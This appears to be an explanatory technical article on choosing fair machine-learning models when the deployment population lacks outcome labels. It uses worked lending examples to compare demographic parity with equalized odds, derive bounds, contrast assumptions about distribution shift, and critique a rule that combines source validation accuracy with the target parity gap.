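# Choosing fair models without target labels: validation accuracy and demographic parity in place of equalized odds

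## What can be measured when the deployment data have no labels?

Model selection means choosing which of several trained models to use, usually the most accurate. Fairness-aware selection also looks for a model that treats groups of people, such as women and men, alike by some measure. Two common measures are demographic parity, which compares how often a model gives each group a favourable prediction, and equalized odds, which compares how often it is right and wrong in each group. Equalized odds therefore requires a record of what happened to the people in each group. Organisations often have such records for the population on which they built their models but not for the population on which they plan to use them. Researchers in that position sometimes pick the model that best combines accuracy on the old population with a small demographic-parity difference, and hope that it also does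 well on equalized odds.

### A lender in a new region

Consumer credit data can lack labels because repayment outcomes take time to observe. In *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History*, Chioda, Gertler and colleagues (2025) studied about 155,000 credit cards that RappiCard, the financial arm of a delivery app, issued in Mexico between November 2020 and May 2023 to people with little or no credit history. They counted customers as defaulters if they fell at least 60 days behind within twelve months of getting the card. This outcome takes a year to observe, so the researchers needed repayment data up to May 2024 for the cards issued in May 2023. Women held 38% of the cards, and 22% of all cardholders became delinquent within the year.

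Suppose a lender like this one opens in a region where it has never lent. Each application includes the applicant's age, phone type, order history and sex. The lender will have no repayment records for these people for a year, but it has to start approving and refusing applications now, and it has several models it could use.

The old customers form the *source* population and the new applicants form the *target*. For each person in the source, the lender has all the model's inputs X, the sensitive attribute A (here sex) and the label Y (1 if the person repaid, 0 if not). For each person in the target, it has only X and A. The model's prediction is Ŷ, with Ŷ = 1 for an approval. *Fairness under Covariate Shift* (Havaldar, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) and *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) use exactly the same kinds of data. A target can also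 be the same place at a later date. Asiaee and Aryan's opening example is a hospital that trains a risk model on patients from 2019 and uses it in 2023, after the disease has become more common in one demographic group.

The *candidates* are the models the lender chooses from. They may be different kinds of model, one model saved at different points in training, or one kind of model trained under different settings. For example, Chioda and colleagues used a search procedure to try settings for a single type of decision-tree model, and each setting in such a search produces a candidate.

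Choosing a fair model is a separate job from training one. Training for fairness means changing the data or the training objective so that the predictions treat groups more alike, and a large literature covers it. Someone still has to choose a model afterwards, often from more candidates, because most of these methods have a setting for how much weight fairness gets. The method that Havaldar and colleagues propose has two such weights, and their grid search selected a different pair of values on each of their four datasets. The natural way to choose is to score every candidate on the people it will serve. Researchers who have target labels in a benchmark can do this, and the practice is called *oracle selection*. The lender can't do it because it has no target labels.

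*Fair Classification via Domain Adaptation* (2022) also starts from a credit scorer that expands into a new market, but there the applicants' sex is unavailable, which is a different problem with different remedies. In what follows, the target data always include A but never Y.

### Rates and gaps

All the measures come from each group's confusion table, which counts how often each prediction occurs with each outcome. The two tables below are invented examples for 100 women and 100 men in the source data.

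| Women | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Did not repay | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 56 | 44 | 100 |

| Men | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Did not repay | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

(In real lending nobody sees whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The tables pretend otherwise for now.)

For a group a, four rates matter:

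$$\pi_a = P(Y=1 \mid A=a) \qquad AR_a = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a)$$

$$TPR_a = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=a) \qquad FPR_a = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, A=a)$$

The *base rate* π is the share of the group whose true outcome is positive: 0.60 for the women and 0.80 for the men. The *acceptance rate* AR is the share whom the model approves, 0.56 and 0.80. The *true positive rate* TPR is the share of repayers whom the model approves, which is 48/60 = 0.80 for women and 72/80 = 0.90 for men. The *false positive rate* FPR is the share of non-repayers whom it approves, 8/40 = 0.20 and 8/20 = 0.40. One identity ties the four together:

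$$AR_a = \pi_a \, TPR_a + (1-\pi_a)\, FPR_a$$

For the women this gives 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.56, as it should, because everyone the model approves is either a repayer or a non-repayer and the identity adds up the two groups.

The *demographic-parity gap* is the absolute difference between the groups' acceptance rates:

$$\text{DP gap} = |AR_0 - AR_1|$$

The *equalized-odds gap* averages the differences in the two error-related rates:

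$$\text{EO gap} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|TPR_0 - TPR_1| + |FPR_0 - FPR_1|\big)$$

In the example, the demographic-parity gap is 0.24 and the equalized-odds gap is (0.10 + 0.20)/2 = 0.15. Accuracy, the share of all predictions that match the outcome, is 164/200 = 0.82.

Researchers combine the two differences in more than one way, so published equalized odds numbers may not be comparable. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) takes the larger difference, which would be 0.20 here. Asiaee and Aryan add the two, which would give 0.30. Reports of demographic parity also vary. *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (2024) divides the smaller acceptance rate by the larger, so 1 means perfect parity and this example scores 0.70.

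Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* that the EU's data-protection regulation and its AI Act both bear on automated decisions, but neither specifies how to measure bias. They also give a reason why someone might care about equalized odds in particular. Doctors want a test to catch an illness equally often in the women and men who have it, but they don't want to diagnose it equally often in both sexes if it is more common in one.

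### What each dataset supports

Without labels, the lender can fill in only the bottom row of each of the two confusion tables. It can run any candidate model on the new applicants and count the approvals among women and among men. The table below sorts the quantities by whether they can be measured without labels.

| Quantity | Labelled source data (X, A, Y) | Unlabelled target data (X, A) |
|---|---|---|
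| Mix of inputs in each group | source value | target value |
| Acceptance rates, demographic-parity gap | source value | target value |
| Base rates | source value | unavailable |
| TPR, FPR, equalized-odds gap | source value | unavailable |
| Accuracy | source value | unavailable |

*Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* uses demographic parity primarily because it can be measured directly on an unlabelled test set. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls the measure especially salient where reliable outcomes are hard to obtain and a positive decision is desirable, as in credit, employment and criminal justice. Havaldar and colleagues point out that equalized odds can't even be evaluated without labels. Three of the fairness-training methods they survey, including adversarial debiasing, have one version for demographic parity and another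 for equalized odds, and only the equalized-odds versions require labels.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) examines what the operators of a deployed system can measure after the model has made predictions on new inputs but before anyone has acted on those predictions. At that point, accuracy and equalized odds are extremely hard and often impossible to estimate, but demographic parity is among the measures that need no labelled data.

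The demographic-parity gap can be measured without labels, but the estimate is noisy when the sample is small. Havaldar and colleagues used only 50 unlabelled target people in their main experiments. If these were 25 women and 25 men, with true acceptance rates of 0.56 and 0.80, the measured gap would have a standard error of about 0.13, against a true gap of 0.24. Two candidate models whose gaps differ by 0.05 would be indistinguishable. With 2,500 people of each sex, the standard error would fall to about 0.013, which is small enough to tell them apart.

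When a metric can't be measured on the target data, its value on the source data can serve as an estimate. This sometimes works, but the quality of the estimate depends on how the two populations differ. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) tested this on US census data, with tasks such as predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. It trained models in one state and tested them in another, and found that the results were generally unpredictable, with accuracy and fairness each able to rise or fall.

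### Two labellings of the same predictions

No method can work out equalized odds from the target's inputs and predictions alone, as a small example shows. Suppose the target has ten women and ten men, and a candidate model approves five of each. Consider two ways the outcomes might turn out.

| | 5 women approved | 5 women refused | 5 men approved | 5 men refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First labelling | repay | default | repay | default |
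| Second labelling | repay | default | default | repay |

Under the first labelling, the model makes no errors, so TPR is 1 and FPR is 0 in both groups, and the equalized-odds gap is 0. Under the second, the women's rates are unchanged, but the model has approved exactly the five men it should have rejected, so the men's TPR is 0 and their FPR is 1. The gap is then (1 + 1)/2 = 1, its maximum.

In both cases, the lender sees the same twenty people with the same inputs and predictions, an acceptance rate of one half in each group, and a demographic-parity gap of 0. The base rates are also one half in both cases, so knowing how many women and how many men would repay would not help the lender tell the two cases apart. Any formula that uses only these data returns the same number for both labellings, and that number is wrong for at least one of them.

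Without target labels, we also cannot choose between models by equalized-odds gap or target accuracy. A second candidate that approves the same five women but the *other* five men also has a demographic-parity gap of 0. Under the first labelling, the first candidate has an equalized-odds gap of 0 and a target accuracy of 100%, while the second has a gap of 1 and an accuracy of 50%. Under the second labelling, the two candidates swap values.

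The gap can vary even without a labelling as extreme as the second, in which the model is exactly backwards for men. If one approved man and one refused man in the first labelling swap outcomes, the men's TPR becomes 0.8 and their FPR 0.2, for a gap of 0.2. Two such swaps give a gap of 0.4, and so on up to 1, with the visible data unchanged throughout. A lender might doubt the second labelling because its models worked for men in the source, but that experience is not part of the target data. Relying on it assumes that the link between inputs and repayment is similar in the two places. That assumption may be a good one, but the unlabelled data cannot confirm it.

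The same obstacle arises in machine learning outside the study of fairness. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version for accuracy. Suppose we know the source distribution, including its labels, and the distribution of target inputs exactly. We can then recover an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target if and only if this knowledge, together with our assumptions about the shift, determines a unique probability of each label for each target input. In that sense, estimating an arbitrary model's accuracy is as hard as finding the best model. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives an example in which a learner must decide whether the horizontal or the vertical coordinate matters in the target. No amount of labelled source data and unlabelled target data can settle this, because the two possible targets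 differ only in their labels.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) is mathematically the closest of these works to equalized odds. It studies classifiers that return a short list of plausible labels, which must contain the right label often enough within every true class, not merely on average. The TPR and FPR compared by equalized odds are also rates within a true class. The paper constructs two target populations that can't be told apart without target labels but require different classifier settings. A method that meets the requirement in both populations has to return needlessly long lists in one of them. This remains true even with unlimited unlabelled target inputs, so a larger sample doesn't help, although it does reduce the noise in the demographic-parity gap.

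### How far the acceptance rate narrows the possibilities

The unlabelled data do exclude some values of TPR, provided that one also knows the base rate. Within one group, let p be the share of people who are both approved and repayers. That share can't exceed the share approved, nor the share of repayers, so p ≤ AR and p ≤ π. It can't be negative either. And if AR and π add up to more than 1, the approved and the repayers must overlap by at least the excess, so p ≥ AR + π − 1. TPR is p divided by π, which gives

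$$\max\left(0, \frac{AR+\pi-1}{\pi}\right) \le TPR \le \min\left(1, \frac{AR}{\pi}\right)$$

These are an instance of the Fréchet–Hoeffding inequalities, which bound how far two events can overlap given only how common each is. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) uses the same inequalities for the reverse problem, where Y is recorded and A is missing, to prove that TPR differences between groups cannot be recovered in that setting. For a given TPR, the earlier identity gives FPR = (AR − π·TPR)/(1 − π).

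For a group with AR = π = 0.4, the lower bound on TPR is max(0, −0.5) = 0 and the upper bound is min(1, 1) = 1, so TPR could be any value from 0 to 1. In a group of 100, the 40 people approved may be the 40 who would repay, which gives an FPR of 0, or they may all come from the 60 who would not, which gives an FPR of 40/60, about 0.67. Two groups with these numbers would have a demographic-parity gap of 0, but their equalized-odds gap could be anywhere from 0 to 0.83.

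The bounds on TPR are tighter when the model approves nearly everyone or nearly no one. If the base rate is 0.4 and the model approves 90% of the group, TPR is at least 0.75, even if everyone it refuses would have repaid. If the base rate is 0.8 and the model approves 10%, TPR is at most 0.125. A lender choosing between serious candidate models will seldom see approval rates this extreme.

The invented lender from the confusion tables is a more ordinary case. Suppose the tables describe the new region, where the lender observes only the acceptance rates (0.56 for women, 0.80 for men) but knows the base rates (0.60 and 0.80) from another source. TPR then lies between 0.27 and 0.93 for women and between 0.75 and 1 for men, while FPR could be anywhere from 0 to 1 in both groups. The equalized-odds gap could therefore be as small as 0.03 or as large as 0.87. The true gap in the tables was 0.15,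 but the lender has no evidence that favours this value over 0.6.

The lender cannot compute base rates itself, because it has no labels for the target. A credit bureau might publish repayment rates by region and sex, but a rate for existing borrowers may not hold for people who have never borrowed. If a group's base rate is unknown and the model approves some of its members and refuses others, the group's TPR can take any value from 0 to 1.

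### Assumptions about the shift

Getting an estimate rather than bounds requires an assumption about how the target differs from the source. Two common assumptions are that the distribution of outcomes given inputs stays the same, or that the distribution of inputs given outcomes does.

*Covariate shift* keeps the chance of a positive outcome fixed for people with given inputs in a given group, and lets the mix of people change. In the notation of Havaldar and colleagues, with S for source and T for target,

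$$P_T(Y \mid X, A) = P_S(Y \mid X, A), \qquad P_T(X, A) \neq P_S(X, A)$$

For the lender, this would mean that a 23-year-old woman with a given phone and order history is as likely to repay in the new region as in the old one, though the new region may have more such women. The target's inputs must also fall within the range the source covered, because the source has no data on outcomes outside that range.

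*Group-conditional prior shift* fixes the other direction. Among people of a given group with a given outcome, the inputs look as they did before, while the base rates move, possibly by different amounts in different groups. Asiaee and Aryan define it as

$$P_T(X \mid Y, A) = P_S(X \mid Y, A), \qquad \pi_{T,a} \text{ may differ from } \pi_{S,a}$$

Here the lender would be assuming that female repayers and female defaulters in the new region each resemble their counterparts in the old one, and that only their proportions have changed. A local recession would fit this assumption if it pushed more people into default without changing what defaulters look like in the data.

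Either assumption, together with the source labels and the target inputs, determines the model's error rates on the target, at least if its predictions carry some information about the outcome. But both assumptions can fit the same data and give different error rates. Garg and colleagues show this for accuracy with a pair of bell curves, and the same is true in a simpler example with one yes-or-no input.

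Suppose the source contains 1,000 women. Of the 500 who repaid, 450 ordered regularly from the app, and of the 500 who defaulted, 150 did. The model approves regular customers and refuses everyone else. Its source accuracy is 80% and its FPR is 0.30. In the new region, the lender sees that 78% of female applicants order regularly, compared with 60% in the source.

| Assumption | Base rate | Accuracy | FPR |
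|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Group-conditional prior shift | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.30 |

Under covariate shift, regular customers still repay 75% of the time and the rest 12.5% of the time, and reweighting those figures to the new mix gives the first row. Under group-conditional prior shift, 78% can be regular customers only if 80% of the women are repayers, which gives the second row. The model gets slightly worse in the new region under the first assumption and clearly better under the second. The lender's data, including the 78% acceptance rate, are the same in both cases, so the lender needs outside information about the new region's economy to choose between the two assumptions.

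### What some labels would add

Instead of relying on an assumption, an auditor can collect outcomes for part of the target population, and the sample may not have to be very large. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, use a small labelled sample to predict the missing outcomes in a large unlabelled one, then combine the two. In two medical audits, one on health records and one on images, this cut the variance of the fairness estimates by about half compared with using the labelled sample alone, which is roughly the reduction that doubling the labelled sample would have given.

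In lending, though, a lender learns whether a person repays only if it lends to that person, a problem called selective labels. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that demographic parity can still be measured directly in this setting, but measures that depend on Y cannot. If the women in the first confusion table were new applicants, the lender would know after a year that 48 of the 56 it approved had repaid, but not how many of the 44 it refused would have. TPR would be 1 if none of those 44 would have repaid and 48/92, or 0.52, if all of them would have. FPR could be anything from 0.15 to 1. A predictive model can fill in the missing outcomes, as in that paper, but its errors then distort the fairness estimate, and a model trained on approved applicants has no data on refused ones. The direct remedy is to approve a random sample of the people whom the model would refuse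 and see who repays, but the lender would then make some bad loans and have to wait another year.

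## How does the selection rule work, and why is it used?

The lender can already measure each candidate model's accuracy on old customers (validation accuracy) and the difference in its approval rates for new male and female applicants (the demographic-parity gap). Under the *proxy rule*, the lender chooses the model with the best combination of the two. The demographic-parity gap stands in for the equalized-odds gap, which nobody can compute yet.

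### The procedure

1. Train the candidates on labelled source data, and hold some of those data back for validation.
2. Run each candidate on the held-back source customers and compute its accuracy.
3. Run each candidate on unlabelled target applicants and compute its demographic-parity gap. (Another version of the rule computes the gap on the held-back source customers instead.)
4. Combine the accuracy and the gap into one score, or set a limit on one and look for the best value of the other.
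5. Deploy the candidate that comes out best.

Stan and Rostami (2023) state the rule almost in this form in *Preserving Fairness in AI under Domain Shift*. They trained a neural network on one part of a dataset (the source) and adapted it to a different part (the target) without using the target's labels. One of their datasets was Adult, 1994 US census records that researchers use to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. In one experiment, the source was white people with more than 12 years of education, and the target was non-white people with less than 12. About 47% of the source earned more than $50,000, against 9% of the target.

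The researchers scored each model by subtracting its demographic-parity gap on the target test set from its accuracy on a validation set. They explained that they could not select models using the other fairness measures they report because those need test labels. They don't define the validation set, but it presumably comes from the source, since they plot its accuracy separately from target accuracy. They also don't say whether the candidates were different training weights, different points in the 45,000 training steps, or both.

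The score combines accuracy on the source population with the demographic parity gap on the target population. A model with a score of 0.70 might have 75% accuracy on the source and a gap of 0.05 on the target, but the score doesn't measure its accuracy on the target.

### Three ways to combine accuracy and the gap

Suppose the lender trained its standard model without regard to fairness, and that model has a validation accuracy of 0.82. The lender has also trained three fairer candidates, P, Q and R.

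| Candidate | Validation accuracy | Target gap | Accuracy minus gap | At least 95% of standard accuracy? | Distance to ideal point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.69 | yes | **0.225** |
| Q | 0.79 | **0.09** | 0.70 | yes | 0.228 |
| R | 0.74 | 0.02 | **0.72** | no | 0.261 |

If the lender subtracts the gap from the accuracy, as Stan and Rostami did, it picks R. This treats one point of gap as worth one point of accuracy, which the lender may not intend. The lender could instead multiply the gap by a weight before subtracting it. With a weight of 0.5 it would pick P, with 0.7 it would narrowly pick Q, and with 1 it picks R. A weighted difference can also miss reasonable candidates. If Q's gap were 0.10 instead of 0.09, no weight would select it, even though neither P nor R beats it on both measures.

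A second approach is to set an accuracy floor and choose the model with the smallest gap among those that meet it. *Deep Fair Learning* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) used a floor of 95% of the standard model's validation accuracy. For the lender this is 0.95 × 0.82 = 0.779, which rules out R and leaves Q with the smallest gap. A floor is easy to explain, since the lender is agreeing to at most about four more wrong decisions per hundred. But the cutoff is strict and measured accuracy is noisy, so a model can be excluded by chance. With 1,000 validation customers, a candidate whose true accuracy is 0.79 would fall below 0.779 about one time in five.

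Shi and colleagues had labelled validation data and minimised the average of two fairness measures instead of using the proxy rule. One measure combines the TPR and FPR differences, so it needs labels, and it is zero only when equalized odds holds. The other is the largest difference between the groups' score distributions, which is closer to demographic parity. A lender without target labels could keep Shi and colleagues' floor and replace the average with the demographic-parity gap on the target data.

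When no candidate reached the accuracy floor, the researchers chose the most accurate one. This seems to have happened often on their Bank dataset, where the task is to predict whether a client will take out a term deposit. The standard model was 90.69% accurate, which puts the floor at about 86.2%. Seven of the nine competing methods were between 59% and 73% accurate, so the researchers presumably chose those models for accuracy alone.

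The last column of the table measures how far each candidate lies from an ideal point with an accuracy of 1 and a gap of 0:

$$\text{distance} = \sqrt{(1-\text{accuracy})^2 + \text{gap}^2}$$

By this measure the lender picks P, because squaring makes R's large accuracy loss count heavily against it. *Progress and Prospects for Fairness in Healthcare and Medical Image Analysis* (Xu, Li et al., 2022) describes a similar method, in which researchers choose the model closest to a "utopia point" where every group gets the best possible performance. That method measures distance using each group's performance instead of accuracy and a parity gap.

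The distance is *normalised*, meaning that the researcher first puts the axes on a common scale. One way is to set the best candidate on each measure to 0 and the worst to 1. Q then has the smallest distance, 0.76, against 1 for both P and R. But this scale depends on which candidates are in the pool. Suppose the lender adds a useless model that approves everyone. In the source tables 140 of the 200 customers repaid, so its accuracy is 0.70 and its gap is 0. Adding it stretches the accuracy scale, and the winner changes from Q to R, although neither Q nor R has changed.

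None of these forms is correct in general, because each depends on a judgment about how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap. Xu and colleagues call these strategies "ideal and theoretical" and advise practitioners to decide whether accuracy or fairness matters more for each application. The lender should at least decide this before seeing the candidates' scores, because here it could justify any of the three afterwards.

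### Where to measure the gap

The lender can measure the gap on source customers or on target applicants, which gives two versions of the rule. The source version needs no data from the new region, so the lender could choose a model before opening there. But it assumes that a model that approves men and women at equal rates in the old region will also do so in the new one. The target version avoids this assumption by measuring the gap on applicants in the new region.

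Whether the gap is measured on source or target data can affect which model is selected. Suppose P's gap is 0.05 among old customers (the source) and 0.12 among new applicants (the target), while Q's and R's gaps don't change between the two. If the score is accuracy minus the gap, P ranks first with 0.76 using the source gap, but last with 0.69 using the target gap.

Stan and Rostami's method includes a term that makes the network represent source and target data similarly. When they adapted a model on Adult with this term, the gaps on both populations stayed roughly constant. Without it, target accuracy still improved but the target gap grew on average, so someone tracking only accuracy would have missed the problem.

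Using the target for selection can also make the reported gap too small. Stan and Rostami chose models by their gap on the test set, then reported that same gap. The smallest of several noisy measurements tends to be below its true value. If ten candidates all had a true gap of 0.10 and their measurements had independent errors of about 0.03, the smallest measured gap would average about 0.05. Some of Stan and Rostami's target sets had only 50 or 96 people, so their errors would be larger than 0.03. The lender can avoid the problem by choosing a model on one half of its new applicants and reporting the gap on the other half.

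### Why the rule needs both halves, and why constant models still get through

Accuracy alone does not measure differences between groups. When Stan and Rostami split the Adult dataset at random, so that the source and target were alike, the baseline with no fairness training was the most accurate of the six methods they compared. It also had the largest demographic-parity gap, 0.35.

Selecting on the demographic-parity gap alone is worse, because useless models can have a gap of 0. A model that approves everyone has an acceptance rate, a TPR and an FPR of 1 in both groups, so its demographic-parity and equalized-odds gaps are both 0. Both gaps are also 0 for a model that refuses everyone. The rule includes accuracy largely to exclude such constant models.

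It doesn't always succeed. By simple subtraction, the model that approves everyone scores 0.70 − 0 = 0.70 in the lender's case, which beats P and ties Q. In the Mexican credit-card data described earlier, 22% of cardholders became delinquent, so approving everyone would be 78% accurate and score 0.78, higher than P, Q or R.

An accuracy floor can fail in the same way. The standard model of Shi and colleagues was 77.67% accurate on Adult, so a floor at 95% of that would be 73.8%. In Stan and Rostami's version of Adult, 76% of people earn less than the threshold. On validation data with that share, a model that predicts a low income for everyone would be 76% accurate and have no gap on any measure, so the rule would select it if it were among the candidates.

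*Balanced accuracy* is the average of a model's accuracy on actual positives and its accuracy on actual negatives. Every constant model has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, however lopsided the base rate, so any reasonably good standard model beats it on this measure. But a constant model can still win when the gap is subtracted from balanced accuracy. Stan and Rostami's baseline on the random Adult split had a balanced accuracy of 0.74 and a gap of 0.35, so it scores 0.39, while a constant model has no gap and scores 0.50.

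Stan and Rostami dealt with this by not reporting results for models that predict all 0s or all 1s on the test set. Even so, six of the 36 results they give for competing methods under shift have a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and a gap of 0.00 on all three fairness measures, which is what a constant model would get. Their exclusion also doesn't catch models that are almost constant. A model that approves 99 of every 100 applicants passes the check, but it is hardly more useful to a lender than one that approves everyone. Requiring a minimum share of both approvals and refusals would be a better test.

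Removing constant models can also leave very few to choose from. On the smallest split of COMPAS, where the task is to predict reoffending from criminal records, Stan and Rostami had 292 people in the source and 50 in the target. Their method produced a model with a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and a gap of 1.00, so it gave all the men one prediction and all the women the other. Subtraction gives such a model a score of at most 0, so it is unlikely to have been selected unless they had removed the constant models and had almost no others left. They call the result degenerate and attribute it to the lack of data.

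### Two studies that use parts of the rule

*Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* splits the measurements in the same way but doesn't combine them into one score. A large language model predicts, for example, a person's income from a short description of that person. The candidates are prompts. In each of 100 rounds, a language model writes a new instruction meant to make the predictions fairer, given the demographic parity scores of some earlier instructions. One instruction was to give women and men the positive label with equal probability, but the acceptance rates were still 0.23 for women and 0.35 for men.

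The researchers had 50 labelled validation examples, which they considered too few to measure both accuracy and parity. They used them only for accuracy and measured parity on the test set. They then kept every prompt on the *Pareto frontier*, meaning those that no other prompt beat on both measures. A person still has to pick one of these. The frontier also doesn't screen out constant models, so in the lender's pool it would include the model that approves everyone, along with P, Q and R.

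Accuracy is the less reliable of the two measures in this design. For a prompt that is right 80% of the time, 50 examples give a standard error of almost 0.06, so a good prompt could easily drop off the frontier by chance. Parity is more reliable because three of the four test sets had 1,000 people. The validation and test examples came from the same datasets, so the study shows how to select with few labels but not how well selection works when the population changes.

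Havaldar and colleagues used something close to demographic parity in training. They wanted a small equalized-odds gap on a target without labels, so they reviewed existing methods. Setting aside those built for covariate shift, they concluded that only *representation matching* could impose any fairness measure without labels. A neural network first turns a person's inputs into a list of numbers, called a representation, and then predicts from that list. Representation matching penalises the network when women's and men's representations have different distributions. If the distributions were identical, any prediction based on the representations would have the same acceptance rate in both groups, so the penalty pushes the model towards demographic parity.

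Havaldar and colleagues trained with this penalty, computed on their 50 unlabelled target people, but reported the equalized-odds gap, which they could measure because their benchmark datasets had target labels. Similarly, someone who uses the proxy rule selects a model for demographic parity and hopes it will also have a small equalized-odds gap.

The weight on the penalty matters a great deal, as their results on Adult show.

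| Weight on representation matching | Error | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0% | 0.091 |
| 0.01 | 14.8% | 0.075 |
| 0.1 | 17.9% | 0.074 |
| 1 | 42.3% | 0.093 |

They chose a weight of 0.01 by grid search but never state the criterion, which could have been accuracy on their source validation data, a fairness measure, or the target results themselves. Of all the weights they tried, 0.01 has the lowest error, and its gap is within 0.001 of the lowest. A search on source data might have found this weight, and oracle selection certainly could have. They also ran another grid search for two of the competing methods and reported "the best results", again without naming the measure.

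Of these studies, only Stan and Rostami's states the exact rule, including the formula that combines validation accuracy with the target demographic-parity gap. One example doesn't show that the rule is common, and how widely researchers use it is unknown. A count of published papers would miss any that use the rule without saying so, and even a detailed paper can omit the selection criterion, as Havaldar and colleagues' does.

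### Reasons to want demographic parity for its own sake

So far the argument for demographic parity has been that the lender can measure it, but some people would prefer it even if they had every label. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues, 2025) recommends it in fields such as criminal justice, where reliable outcomes can be hard to get. It recommends measures based on outcomes where the labels are reasonably accurate and mistakes have serious consequences. The paper gives criminal justice as an example of both cases, so the choice depends on how far one trusts the labels rather than on the field.

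A hypothetical example shows what can go wrong with bad labels. Out of 100 women and 100 men, 80 of each repaid their loans, but a clerical error recorded 20 of the women who repaid as defaulters. The lender sees only the records, which show that 60 women and 80 men repaid. It has two candidate models, one that reproduces the records exactly and one that approves exactly the people who actually repaid.

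| Candidate | Accuracy on records | Demographic-parity gap | Equalized-odds gap on records | True equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the records | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Approves the real repayers | 0.90 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

If the lender scores each model by subtracting the equalized-odds gap on its records from accuracy, the model that copies the clerical fault scores 1.00 and the better model scores 0.65. Subtracting the demographic-parity gap instead gives the better model the higher score, 0.90 to 0.80.

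The proxy rule gives only partial protection because the lender still measures accuracy against the faulty records. If the weight on the gap were below 0.5, the rule would again select the model that copies the fault. It would also select that model under a 95% floor based on that model's accuracy, because the better model is only 90% accurate on the records. If the 20 women had in fact defaulted, the lender's records would look the same, and using demographic parity would lead it to lend to 20 women who could not repay. The lender needs other evidence that its labels are biased before it can count this protection as a reason for using parity.

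Equal acceptance can also be the goal in itself. A lender might want to bring women and men into the credit system at the same rate, perhaps because people build a credit history with their first card. The target gap then measures what the lender cares about, so the rule uses no proxy for fairness. More generally, Shi and colleagues point out that demographic parity and equalized odds reflect different choices about which group differences to remove.

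In other settings, equal acceptance makes little sense as a goal. Xu and colleagues reject it for most healthcare tasks because groups can fall ill at different rates. Stan and Rostami write that a measure based on outcomes is preferable when base rates differ between groups. Based on their figures, the rates differ a lot in the Adult dataset, where about 11% of women and 31% of men earn more than $50,000. By their own account, demographic parity was therefore not the better measure for these data. They used it to select models because they had no target labels.

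## What does demographic parity reveal about equalized odds?

How much Stan and Rostami lost by selecting on demographic parity depends on how closely the demographic-parity gap follows the equalized-odds gap. This is simplest to study in a single population where every rate is known exactly. Such a population has no sampling noise and no change between source and target, so if the proxy rule still picks the wrong model, the error comes from the measure itself.

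### Three parts of a parity gap

Call the two groups 0 and 1. Each group's acceptance rate is π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR, as before. Now imagine a third group that has the base rate of group 1 but whose members the model treats exactly as it treats group 0. Its acceptance rate would be π₁TPR₀ + (1 − π₁)FPR₀. Adding this quantity to the difference in acceptance rates and subtracting it again gives

$$AR_1 - AR_0 = \pi_1(TPR_1 - TPR_0) + (1-\pi_1)(FPR_1 - FPR_0) + (\pi_1-\pi_0)(TPR_0 - FPR_0)$$

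The first two terms compare group 1 with the imaginary group. The first is the difference in how often the model approves people who would repay, weighted by the share of such people in group 1. The second is the same difference for people who would default, weighted by their share in group 1. Equalized odds requires both differences to be zero.

The third term compares the imaginary group with group 0 and is unrelated to equalized odds. It is the difference in base rates multiplied by TPR₀ − FPR₀, which measures how well the model separates repayers from defaulters. The term is zero for a model that approves people at random and grows as the model gets better.

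The lender's first confusion tables had a parity gap of 0.24, with women as group 0 and men as group 1. The three terms are 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08, 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04 and 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.12. So half of the gap would remain even if the model treated men who repay like women who repay, and men who default like women who default. (The exact split depends on which group supplies the reference rates. With the men's TPR and FPR in the third term, it contributes 0.10 instead of 0.12.)

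Differences in base rates can account for very little of the gap in acceptance rates. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, describe a hypothetical lender with 60 orange and 40 blue applicants, of whom 40 and 20 would repay. Their model approves 60% of the orange group and 30% of the blue group. The base rates account for only 0.03 of this 0.30 gap, and the rest comes from a TPR of 0.7 against 0.4 and an FPR of 0.4 against 0.2. A lender that sees only the acceptance rates cannot tell whether its own gap also comes mostly from differences in TPR and FPR.

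### When the base rates are equal

If both groups have the same base rate π, the third term vanishes and the parity gap is |π(TPR₁ − TPR₀) + (1 − π)(FPR₁ − FPR₀)|. Any gap above zero then proves that the model violates equalized odds. It also gives a minimum for the size of the violation:

$$\text{EO gap} \ge \frac{\text{DP gap}}{2\max(\pi,\,1-\pi)}$$

With a base rate of 0.5, the equalized-odds gap is at least as large as the parity gap. With a base rate of 0.7, a parity gap of 0.14 implies an equalized-odds gap of at least 0.10.

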